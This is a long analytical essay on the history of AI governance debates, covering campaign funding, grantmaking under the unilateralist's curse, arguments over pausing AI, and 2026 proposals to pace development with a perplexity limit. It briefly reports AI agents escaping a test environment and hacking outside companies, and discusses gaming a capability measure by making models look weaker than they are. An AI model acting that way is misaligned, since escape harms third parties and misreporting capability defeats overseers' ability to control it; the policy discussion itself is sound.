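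Protect Our Future, a political action committee backed by Bankman-Fried, spent about $11.4 million on the primary, according to ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race*. In April 2022, OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district* reported that no other congressional candidate that year had attracted even half as much outside spending. A committee close to the Democratic leadership also bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn, and six of his rivals condemned the purchase in a joint statement (VanderHart, 2022, *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite*). One of the six also accused Flynn of illegally coordinating with Bankman-Fried, which the campaign denied (Michigan Public, 2022).

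Flynn came second of nine candidates. With about 92 percent of the vote counted, he had 18.6 percent and Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, had 36.6 percent (GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon U.S. House*, 2022). Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put total spending on Flynn's behalf at $14 million, or more than $1,200 a vote, compared with about $100 for Salinas.

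Moss considered the campaign one of the riskiest things the movement had ever done, but thought it had hardly politicised longtermism. Daniel_Eth (2022) had reached a similar view the day after the vote, in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*. Opponents attacked the cryptocurrency money, Flynn's inexperience and his record of voting in only two of the previous 30 elections. They did not attack effective altruism, even though Flynn was a vegan who had written about superintelligent AI with Bostrom. Two major articles about his links to the movement were mostly favourable. Eth cautioned that this was a single Democratic primary.

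The primary was a poor test of partisanship because all of Flynn's opponents were Democrats, and an issue becomes partisan when one party adopts it and the other turns against it. The general election would have been a much better test. Forecasters rated the seat a toss-up or as leaning Democratic (Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*), so Republicans would have had good reason to attack him. Moss acknowledged that only the primary had taken place. Flynn's main subject was also easier to agree on than AI regulation, and three months was a short time to judge the effect on a movement's reputation.

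Even a fair test would have provided only a little evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such campaigns cause lasting partisan damage either 5 percent or 30 percent of the time, and that both rates seem equally likely. One harmless campaign would lower the probability that the higher rate is correct from 50 percent to 42 percent, and ten would lower it to below 5 percent. More evidence is available now, since AI safety PACs became a major source of money in the 2026 midterm elections (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026), and the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026).

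The primary is better evidence about Bergal's third fear, making a bad impression. Carol Greenough, a local Democratic official whose group had hosted Flynn at a forum, wrote a long comment under Daniel_Eth's post. Greenough found Flynn's record and platform unclear, and counted fewer than ten Oregon donors to his campaign outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. About 450 contributions to Flynn had come from other states. Greenough thought effective altruists would have done more for pandemic preparedness by spending that money on approaching Salinas, and that the campaign had lacked humility.

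Greenough also objected to Protect Our Future's series of attacks on Salinas. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced the sources behind an advertisement calling Salinas a drug company lobbyist and found it very misleading. "Yeah, bummer, not happy about this," Muehlhauser replied. American law bars committees like Protect Our Future from coordinating with candidates, so Flynn could not legally have supervised the advertising. Bergal's list of risks omits the possibility that political allies will damage a group's reputation without consulting it.

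The campaign also showed how uneven the movement's caution was. In the same discussion, Moss contrasted the enthusiasm for one of the movement's own members with its usual resistance to political activism. Many people in the movement donated the legal maximum to Flynn, even though a small organisation that wanted to brief civil servants had to meet a high bar for funding.

### Whether there was anything worth asking for

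Bergal disagreed with Moss mainly about the projects' upside rather than their risk. None of the rejected projects she could remember had seemed to her to have a very large upside. Many were proposals to work on AI policy, and she thought the field lacked good concrete requests to make of policymakers. By the arithmetic Muehlhauser had used for Open Philanthropy's grants, if a project's benefit is small, even a modest chance of harm is enough to make it not worth funding.

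In September Hilton objected, as in the debate with Muehlhauser, that low-risk requests were easy to find, and pointed to a database of more than 250 proposals for reducing existential risk. But Hilton agreed that AI policy in Britain had very little chance of reducing existential risk, and thought the requests were safe but probably weak. This view was closer than it first appeared to that of Bergal, who doubted that the requests were good enough.

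They also had different projects in mind. None of the applications Hilton knew about had focused on AI. Hilton guessed that an AI catastrophe was about three times as likely as one from engineered diseases or unknown causes, but that British policy work could reduce those other risks about six times more easily. On those figures, a given amount of effort would do twice as much good outside AI. Linch Zhang, another of the fund's managers, agreed that people were much less confused about biosecurity policy than about AI policy. A shortage of good requests on AI was therefore a reason for a high bar for AI projects, but not for projects on pandemics or general risk management.

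Habryka described himself as probably the fund's most sceptical manager about policy work, particularly analysis inside government institutions and general attempts to place clever people in government. He had seen such attempts fail several times, and many people in policy had told him that it was hard to think clearly inside government. He also considered it somewhat uncooperative for a movement to try to get its people into power, and thought that doing so damaged the movement's thinking. He took policy applicants' requests for secrecy as some evidence that their work was adversarial.

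This was close to the opposite of Flynn and Muehlhauser's career advice, and of Ryan Carey's case for learning about institutions from the inside. Habryka and Carey could both be partly right, because an official may learn how a ministry works but lose the time, and perhaps the independence, to question its purpose. Habryka's evidence came from private conversations, which others cannot check.

He also wrote that longtermists had not really had any policy successes. One commenter objected that hardly anyone had funded such work, but Habryka pointed to CSET and at least $20 million in other policy projects. Hilton later offered the parliamentary group as a counterexample, estimating that it produced a policy change about every nine months for every £35,000 spent, and admitted to being biased. A count of policy changes is useful evidence that a small group can influence a government, but weaker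 evidence that the changes mattered much for the long-term future.

Bergal said that Habryka had been the main evaluator for almost none of the fund's policy applications. She had asked him to question Hilton because she expected Hilton to be open to a frank discussion. So the hour Habryka spent asking whether policy work was worthwhile at all mostly reflected his own attitude, rather than the fund's, as Hilton had inferred. Habryka said he asked AI alignment researchers similar questions.

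### One enthusiast or one veto

The argument about particular projects raised a more general problem of how a group should decide when its members disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses cases in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm.

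Everyone in the model is unselfish and unbiased. Each person estimates the value of the step, *V*, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, each person correctly rejects a harmful step with probability *F*(−*V*), and all *N* people reject it with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The chance that at least one person acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, which rises as the group grows.

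Suppose ten people independently judge a policy project whose true value is −1, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16 percent chance of approving it. If one approval is enough, the project has an 82 percent chance of going ahead, although a typical judge would reject it.

When any member of a group can block a step, the problem is reversed, and the group does too few good things rather than too many harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can veto a resolution that all the others support. If the project's true value is +1 and each of the ten judges has a veto, each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly objecting, and the chance that at least one blocks it is again 82 percent.

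Hilton advised policy applicants to stop applying to the fund and try others, and at least one had already got funding elsewhere. The most optimistic funder could therefore decide whether a project went ahead, which is a reason for each funder to be stricter. Hilton worried about the reverse problem within a funder, where a manager without policy experience might ask several outside experts about a risky grant and drop it if any of them objected. If the experts disagreed widely, as Bergal said they did, nearly every project might have at least one opponent. Hilton did not know whether this ever happened.

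Habryka answered that the fund generally paid for a project if at least one manager was excited about it, and that another manager needed a strong reason to block it. But Hilton had asked about outsiders, and Habryka then explained that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, though it might have consulted more on policy. He added that in policy and biosecurity a negative opinion usually meant no grant. Bergal's account gave advisers less power to block grants. She weighed each adviser's opinion by how much she trusted that person's judgement.

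The table shows how much the choice of rule matters. It uses the same invented judges, whose errors are independent.

| Rule for funding a project | Chance of funding it if its value is −1 | Chance of funding it if its value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of ten can approve it | 82% | almost 100% |
| Any one of ten can veto it | almost 0% | 18% |
| Any one of five managers can approve it, and either of two advisers can veto it | 1.5% | 71% |
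| A majority of five decides | 3% | 97% |

The fourth rule is roughly what Habryka described for policy grants. It is far from Hilton's worst case, but it still rejects nearly three in ten good projects, almost all because of the advisers. A simple majority would do much better, and Bostrom and colleagues found that majority voting came close to the best possible result in their model. Real judges who share friends and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of voting.

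People can also correct for the curse on their own if they know how many others are in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, when the true values of projects vary around zero as much as the errors do, two people who can each act alone should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. By symmetry, an adviser who is one of four with a veto should use it only if their estimate is below −1. An adviser a fund consults privately may not know whether the fund has asked anyone else, in which case they can't make this adjustment.

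Longtermists usually cited the curse as a reason not to act, but the paper warns that if a group is already biased against acting, deferring further to the cautious makes the bias worse. The fund's high bar for contact with policymakers, its reliance on advisers and its managers' doubts about AI proposals all favoured inaction. Each may have been sensible, but anyone who weighed the three separately risked counting the same worry more than once.

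The fund closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers wrote that some of the most exciting grants, including work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, had been legally complex or had put the reputation of the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, at risk. Over time the manager had come to consider only what the host could comfortably handle, so projects could go unfunded without anyone vetoing them. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable.

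The Long-Term Future Fund's successor has a full-time team and treats AI governance as one of its main subjects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) promised funding that would be fast, early and "tolerant of failure". Bergal, however, had been more worried about policy projects that get the wrong policy adopted or leave a bad impression than about money lost on projects that fail.

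## Slowing AI down: from avoided subject to open proposal

Bergal saw few good requests to make of policymakers, but newcomers usually thought right away of asking everyone to build advanced AI more slowly, since it could be catastrophic. The veterans Muehlhauser consulted disagreed about whether that would help.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in effective altruism, heard this question more often than any other when he wrote about AI safety. In his August 2022 post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he explained why most of the field was not trying to slow AI down.

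### Alexander's reasons for leaving the companies alone

Alexander compared AI to a world where oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties and treated each other's work as parts of one project. People worried about dangerous AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Alexander's main worry about a campaign against the companies was that it would slow the wrong ones. In 2022, he thought, shaming would work best on the three companies that took safety arguments seriously, and if they slowed down, developers such as Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that a thirty-year gap might change the answer, because safety research could advance enormously in that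 time.

Government regulation could bind all the American companies. Alexander considered a coalition with trade unions and privacy campaigners, and even a rule allowing only three large companies to do the research, slowly and carefully. Those companies would probably welcome such a rule. But American rules would not bind China, which might then build advanced AI in 2048. He described an agreement with China as "not technically prevented by the laws of physics" but very hard to achieve. AI policy specialists asked him in reply whether it was harder than the technical problem of making AI safe, and he conceded the point.

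He also expected a campaign to alienate the field's allies. The companies paid for good safety research, gave the researchers access to their newest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety. If the field tried to stop their work, they might come to see the field the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

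Only some of these arguments concern sign uncertainty. The argument about Facebook does, since a successful campaign would put a less careful developer in front. The argument about China is partly about feasibility and partly about sign, because an American slowdown without China could be worse than none. Losing friends is a side effect that the field would suffer even if the campaign achieved nothing.

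The comparison between OpenAI and Facebook also assumes that a careful developer would know how to control such a system. If nobody has worked that out by 2040, OpenAI's good intentions will help little, and four more years of research might help more.

### Overhang: the progress that accumulates during a pause

Another argument was that when a pause ended, developers could use all the improvements made during it at once. Chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better algorithms even while nobody was allowed to train a larger model. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought an overhang would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over, because more computing power and better algorithms would already be available to it.

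How serious this is depends on when the pause happens. In an invented example, AI capability rises by one unit a year and becomes dangerous at six units. A two-year pause begins after either one year or five. When it ends, developers advance at three units a year until they have used up the overhang. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, either as fast as before ("full accumulation") or half as fast because investors lose interest in products that nobody is allowed to build ("half accumulation").

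| Scenario | Time until AI is dangerous | Time spent on the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 years | 1 year |
| Early pause, full accumulation | 6 years | 1 year |
| Early pause, half accumulation | 7 years | 1 year |
| Late pause, full or half accumulation | 7 years 4 months | 2 years 4 months |

With full accumulation, the early pause gains no time and squeezes three years of progress into one. The late pause gains time, which researchers spend working with systems that are informative because they are nearly dangerous. But once it ends, the last unit takes only four months, and the plan works only if developers recognise the right moment to stop and are able to do so.

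The overhang argument is therefore strong against a short, early pause but much weaker against a later slowdown or a restriction that is lifted gradually. Muehlhauser also put more weight on being able to slow AI later than on slowing it immediately.

### Grace's reply

On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), a long answer to Alexander and others. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was right, but she mainly wanted people to think about it before dismissing it.

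Grace's strongest complaint was that people applied a double standard. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superhuman machine and had been willing to make enormous efforts to do so, but they dropped the idea of persuading people not to build one when they saw that it would be difficult. Grace saw no reason to think that slowing AI was much harder than making it safe before anyone else built a dangerous version. Alexander had already partly conceded this when discussing China.

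#### Technologies that people have held back

Grace listed valuable technologies that society had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Many people had assumed that nobody could stop such technologies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some early genetic engineering. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies, although no treaty required it to.

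She also argued that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

These cases refute the claim that restraint is impossible. They are weaker evidence that it would work for AI, which offers profits in almost every industry as well as military advantages. Nuclear weapons are the closest of her examples in that respect, and several countries built them. The vaccine ban shows that governments can slow a technology for decades, but it probably caused many deaths, so it is not evidence that they choose the right technologies to slow.

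Grace argued that people could coordinate without a world government or a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Nearly everybody avoids eating sand because it is bad for them, and people don't wear Victorian clothes to work because nobody else does. If AI is likely to kill its makers, accurate information might produce much of the restraint needed, and different countries might adopt similar rules for similar reasons. The practical measures she listed included talking researchers out of dangerous projects, agreeing in advance when laboratories should stop, restricting computing power and publishing less.

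#### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace used a simple game to answer the worry about rivals. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, building is always the better choice. She then added a 50 percent chance that each player loses ten units if either one builds. The table gives the first player's expected payoffs.

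| First player's choice | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. More generally, if the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than holding back only if *p* is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better if *p* is below 90 percent.

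Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers and that extinction would be a far greater loss, relative to the research, than they implied. Raising the loss from 10 units to 100 lowers the first threshold from 45 percent to about 8 percent, which is within the 5 to 10 percent range she reported for the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction. But the second threshold stays at 90 percent, because a player who holds back while the other builds faces the same catastrophe. Higher stakes in this game therefore make a mutual slowdown easier to sustain without giving either player a reason to slow down alone.

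The game leaves out safety research, so Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, the opponent raced ahead and ignored safety, and unaligned AI had a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The player's best choice was still to put everything into safety, even though this cut the chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, because half of the benefit of the safety work went to the opponent and a safer winner was worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Other assumptions gave different answers, and Grace concluded only that the case for racing was far from obvious.

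#### Friends, regulators and time

Grace rejected the idea that asking for caution would betray the AI researchers who had been friendly to the safety community. She argued that most of them did not want to destroy the world, and that they had no right to endanger it. They might still retaliate, but she saw this as a practical risk rather than a moral objection. People outside the safety community could also ask for caution without affecting its friendships with researchers.

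She also didn't think regulators had to understand advanced AI to slow it down, because badly designed rules slow things down all the time. This is right about average speed but doesn't address who slows down. Shah's example was limits on computing power for companies that say they are building general AI. Such limits might bind the companies with safety teams and miss those that dismiss the danger and say they are only building powerful tools.

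Grace thought even a delay of a year or two would be valuable, because safety research and policy work would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did when COVID spread in February 2020. She also listed reasons why faster progress might be safer, including the overhang and the possibility that safety research works best on advanced systems. She knew of no decisive analysis of these reasons and thought most could favor either faster or slower progress.

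### Taboo, temperament and a category that was too broad

Grace doubted that these arguments fully explained why people avoided the subject. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on it, and suggested several motives besides uncertainty about whether slowing AI would do good or harm.

People dislike conflict, and trying to slow someone else's project feels more hostile than working on one's own. The phrase "slowing down AI" made some people think of sabotage or terrorism rather than, say, lobbying laboratories to agree on when to pause. Others loved technology and did not want to sound like Luddites, or found the attempt to create minds too interesting to oppose. Some hoped that AI would cure ageing in time to save their own generation. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander that borrows his comparison, pointed out that safety researchers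 and AI developers shared the goal of a technological utopia, while environmentalists and oil companies have no such goal in common.

Grace's evidence came mostly from her own conversations, and she acknowledged that it was one person's view of a large community. People who don't know whether a slowdown would help, and who think the answer matters, should want to study it, so a lack of study would suggest avoidance rather than doubt. The record is mixed. Bostrom had analysed the effects of faster progress in his article on openness, and Muehlhauser had discussed them at length in private. Yet Alexander reported that when he asked policy specialists for their plan, they told him that somebody else was working on it or that it might be secret. This fits a field that had thought about the speed of AI in general but had done little work on how to change it.

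Brundage, who by then worked at OpenAI, agreed with many of Grace's specific points but thought her category of "slowing AI" combined very different things: reducing investment in computing power, moving researchers into safety, restraining product releases and raising the alarm. Some of these were already happening. He suggested using the phrase only for anything that reduced how fast AI capabilities improved, whether or not anyone released the systems. He agreed that there was little work on slowing AI in that sense, but he thought many of Grace's arguments were defenses of AI policy in general.

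His distinction matters for judging whether slowing AI would help or harm. A company that delays a product to test it may hardly affect the rate of progress, because much of the improvement in AI came from cheaper chips and new algorithms that did not depend on sales of the most powerful systems. Such a delay raises few of Alexander's worries, while a national limit on training raises nearly all of them. Grace grouped the two together, which made slowing AI sound more ordinary, but people who opposed the national limit could then dismiss the delay along with it.

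### The 2023 letter and the pause debate

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The letter proposed that laboratories use the time to agree on safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

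No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. The letter therefore did not show whether a pause would make careful developers lose ground or cause an overhang to build up. There was some evidence that public campaigning would not alienate AI developers, since the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were still willing to discuss the danger two months later, when they signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction.

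That September, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, made the most direct case against a pause. Belrose argued that safety researchers learn by trying their ideas on real models, and that a pause would leave them with none stronger than GPT-4. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving, so capabilities could jump when the pause ended, concentrating power in a few hands. Research would also move underground or to countries with weaker rules. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that an indefinite worldwide ban might require a global authority powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

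The best case for a pause used the same reasoning about option value that had once supported holding off on policy. A pause can be ended later, but it may be impossible to undo the creation of a system that people cannot control. Developers did not know how to ensure the safety of a system much more capable than people, and they were improving capabilities faster than safety. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, thought the companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Belrose thought advocates of a pause should have to prove their case, because governments do not halt most new technologies.

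Much of the disagreement is about what to delay. Flynn had wanted to delay policy while AI development continued, whereas supporters of a pause wanted to delay the development of more powerful AI, which required a policy immediately. The aim of avoiding irreversible mistakes favours delaying development if the next few models might be uncontrollable, but much less so if they are harmless and useful to study, particularly if a worldwide ban would be difficult to lift.

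Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later agreed with Belrose about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying them for signs of future danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His company benefited from carrying on, but his point about the models is hard to dispute. Lawmakers and outside inspectors could still have used a delay to prepare, though, and Amodei now counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

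### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building the most capable systems were asking for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

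Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was advancing much faster because it was now helping to build its successors, and the escaped agents had behaved in ways that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He also thought that current models were worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His proposal corresponds to the late pause in the overhang example, although he wanted to slow progress rather than halt it.

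OpenAI then proposed a way to set the pace. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of a measure called perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to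 a company that broke the rules.

#### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. If it assigned probability *p* to the piece that did come next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always assigned the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

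Perplexity is an attractive measure to limit because it is a single number that has tracked progress for years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A limit on perplexity would apply directly to this acceleration.

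#### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight and was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw serious drawbacks in using this one as a limit.

One of these concerned reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the results of the earlier stage, so a limit on it would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Those gains could be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and much of the difference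 came from reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, a badly chosen limit could push developers towards a more dangerous way of making progress.

Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had warned in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game the measure, staying within the limit by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because −ln *p* has no upper bound as *p* approaches zero.

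A subtler trick would be enough. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to a piece of text that makes up 1 percent of the test, its average loss would rise by about 0.2. That is more than OpenAI's models have recently improved in a year, if both figures use the same units. Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably catch anything this crude. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training method for a plausible reason and worsened its perplexity in the process.

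#### The old objections in a new setting

Alexander's worry that careful developers would fall behind is now an argument for common rules. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and the petition's signers acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind. This matches Grace's game, in which holding back makes sense only if the other player does too.

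China is still the hardest part of slowing AI down. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers feared giving it the lead. Amodei's three steps were outside inspectors inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally agreement with authoritarian governments. The first two steps can start without China, but a long slowdown among American companies would eventually run into the problem Alexander described.

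The overhang argument has also returned in a more precise form. Under a limit on perplexity, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could catch up quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. Rivals could also steal the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues replied that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Regulators could also lift a limit gradually or keep it permanently. Larsen and colleagues supported the proposal but wanted it to restrict research on algorithms as well.

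By contrast, hardly anyone can still object that asking for a slowdown would offend the companies, now that they are asking for one themselves. Critics now worry that the companies have too much say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Alexander had foreseen something similar in 2022, when he wrote that a rule reserving advanced research for three large companies would delight them.

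Most of the 2026 exchange is about what to measure, where to set the limit and who should check it. Some of these choices determine whether a limit would do good or harm. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, a limit on perplexity alone could make AI less safe even if every company obeyed it. Larsen and colleagues thought this gap made the proposal incomplete but still worth adopting, because companies that had accepted one limit could add others later. They made it a condition that a reasonable third party judge compliance, a point OpenAI had left open.

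## From an expert survey to a list of policies, 2022–2023

By the time of the pause letter in March 2023, people in longtermist AI governance were becoming more willing to name policies they favoured. The change is clearest in a survey the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in late 2022 and a list of twelve ideas Luke Muehlhauser published in April 2023.

### What the field thought just before ChatGPT

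In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people who knew about longtermist AI governance to rate 53 possible intermediate goals, and 107 replied. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) described the survey as an attempt to increase strategic clarity, which Muehlhauser had listed among the field's bottlenecks. The survey also asked when respondents expected transformative AI, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning their main plan for getting humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI.

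Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the survey, had also recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for research that might inform its AI policy grants.

Readers had to request access to see even a summary of the results, and the authors expected them to follow a policy on sharing the contents. When a forum user asked why the findings were not in the post itself, Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities cited that policy and said every request had been approved, generally within 24 hours. In July 2023, Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy still applied. He did so partly because the risks and benefits now looked different and partly because the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users.

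A check slows the spread of information even if everyone passes it. It also makes outside criticism less likely, which had already been a drawback of the field's private research. The restriction suggests that in early 2023 longtermists still thought a summary of their own policy opinions could do harm if people shared it carelessly.

Aird described some of the results in mid-2023 in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. The most popular goals included securing and monitoring very large computing clusters around the world, convincing people at leading AI companies that advanced AI poses massive risks, and increasing American or British government spending on security features for AI chips. Respondents also wanted better coordination among the leading companies and a lower risk of conflict between great powers. They disliked increasing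 government spending on AI research in general. Most of the unpopular goals either seemed irrelevant to existential risk or would have sped up AI.

Respondents disagreed a good deal, although their average scores suggest more agreement than Muehlhauser had found in 2021. They used a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, and Aird put the standard deviation of their answers at about 1.3. If the answers followed a bell curve, about one respondent in eight would rate a goal below zero if its average score was 1.5, and more than a third would if its average was 0.5. When asked how likely further research was to change their answers, respondents on average chose a point near the middle of the scale.

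The question was also narrower than whether a goal was good, because respondents had to say how they would feel if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on it for at least five years. Aird thought many respondents would worry about other people pursuing the same goals less carefully. A high score therefore meant that a goal was worth pursuing for a sensible funder, but did not show how much harm a careless campaign for it might do.

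### How the sign depends on the larger plan

Aird's account of theories of victory helps explain why people who agree about a policy's immediate effects may still disagree about whether it is good or bad overall. One theory is that the United States and its allies could use their power to prevent unsafe AI development everywhere. Another relies on international treaties and inspections, like those for nuclear weapons. The 2022 chip export controls probably help the first plan because they keep more advanced AI in the United States and allied countries, but they may make a treaty less likely by increasing tension with China. A reliable way to find out where advanced chips are and what their owners use them for would help both plans.

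Suppose export controls are worth 10 units under the American-led plan and −10 under the treaty plan, while monitoring is worth 6 under either. Someone who finds the two plans equally promising should value the controls at zero and monitoring at 6, and can support monitoring without knowing which plan is better. The survey did not ask people to rate goals separately for each plan, so its results can't show whether respondents reasoned this way, but such reasoning would help explain why monitoring was so popular.

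### What a poll can and cannot settle

Polling experts about goals cannot replace reasoning back from the desired outcome, because even a popular suggestion needs an argument that it would work. Someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe can ask what would have to happen first, find the main barriers, and look for ways around them. This might lead to a valuable goal that nobody has thought of, whereas people answering a questionnaire mostly rank goals that its authors already know. The survey did ask for further suggestions, and more than one respondent proposed independent organisations that would audit AI companies or their models.

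The respondents' judgments were also not independent. Aird estimated that only about 100 people worked on AI governance because of existential risk, so many of the 107 respondents had probably read the same papers and discussed them with one another. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.2, their average answer would be about as informative as the average of five independent opinions.

A poll is useful for telling people what their colleagues believe. The unilateralist's curse is worst when people act without consulting anyone, but a group can also hold back because each member wrongly assumes that the others object. Aird thought that for a couple of years the field had put slightly too much emphasis on how hard it was to know what to do. The survey showed fairly broad support for some goals, which Aird took as a mandate for sensible efforts to pursue them.

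### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on 17 April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4. It listed policies that he thought would reduce existential risk from AI in expectation. He was speaking for himself, not for Open Philanthropy, and he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares.

Several of the ideas were about controlling chips and models. The government would restrict exports of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, for example those trained with at least $1 billion worth of computing power at the prices of the time. This was meant to limit how many people could obtain the most dangerous models. Muehlhauser also wanted some limits on online access, because a customer could collect enough of a model's answers to train a smaller model that performed similarly. Flynn had argued in 2020 that controls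 on AI software would fail because companies gave it away, but Muehlhauser's proposal would cover only the largest models.

The most advanced chips would have to include security features. These could check whether the chips' owners were complying with the law, limit how many chips could work together, or shut the chips down remotely in an emergency. Manufacturers could add some of these functions to existing chips through updates, but features built into the silicon of new chips would be harder to tamper with.

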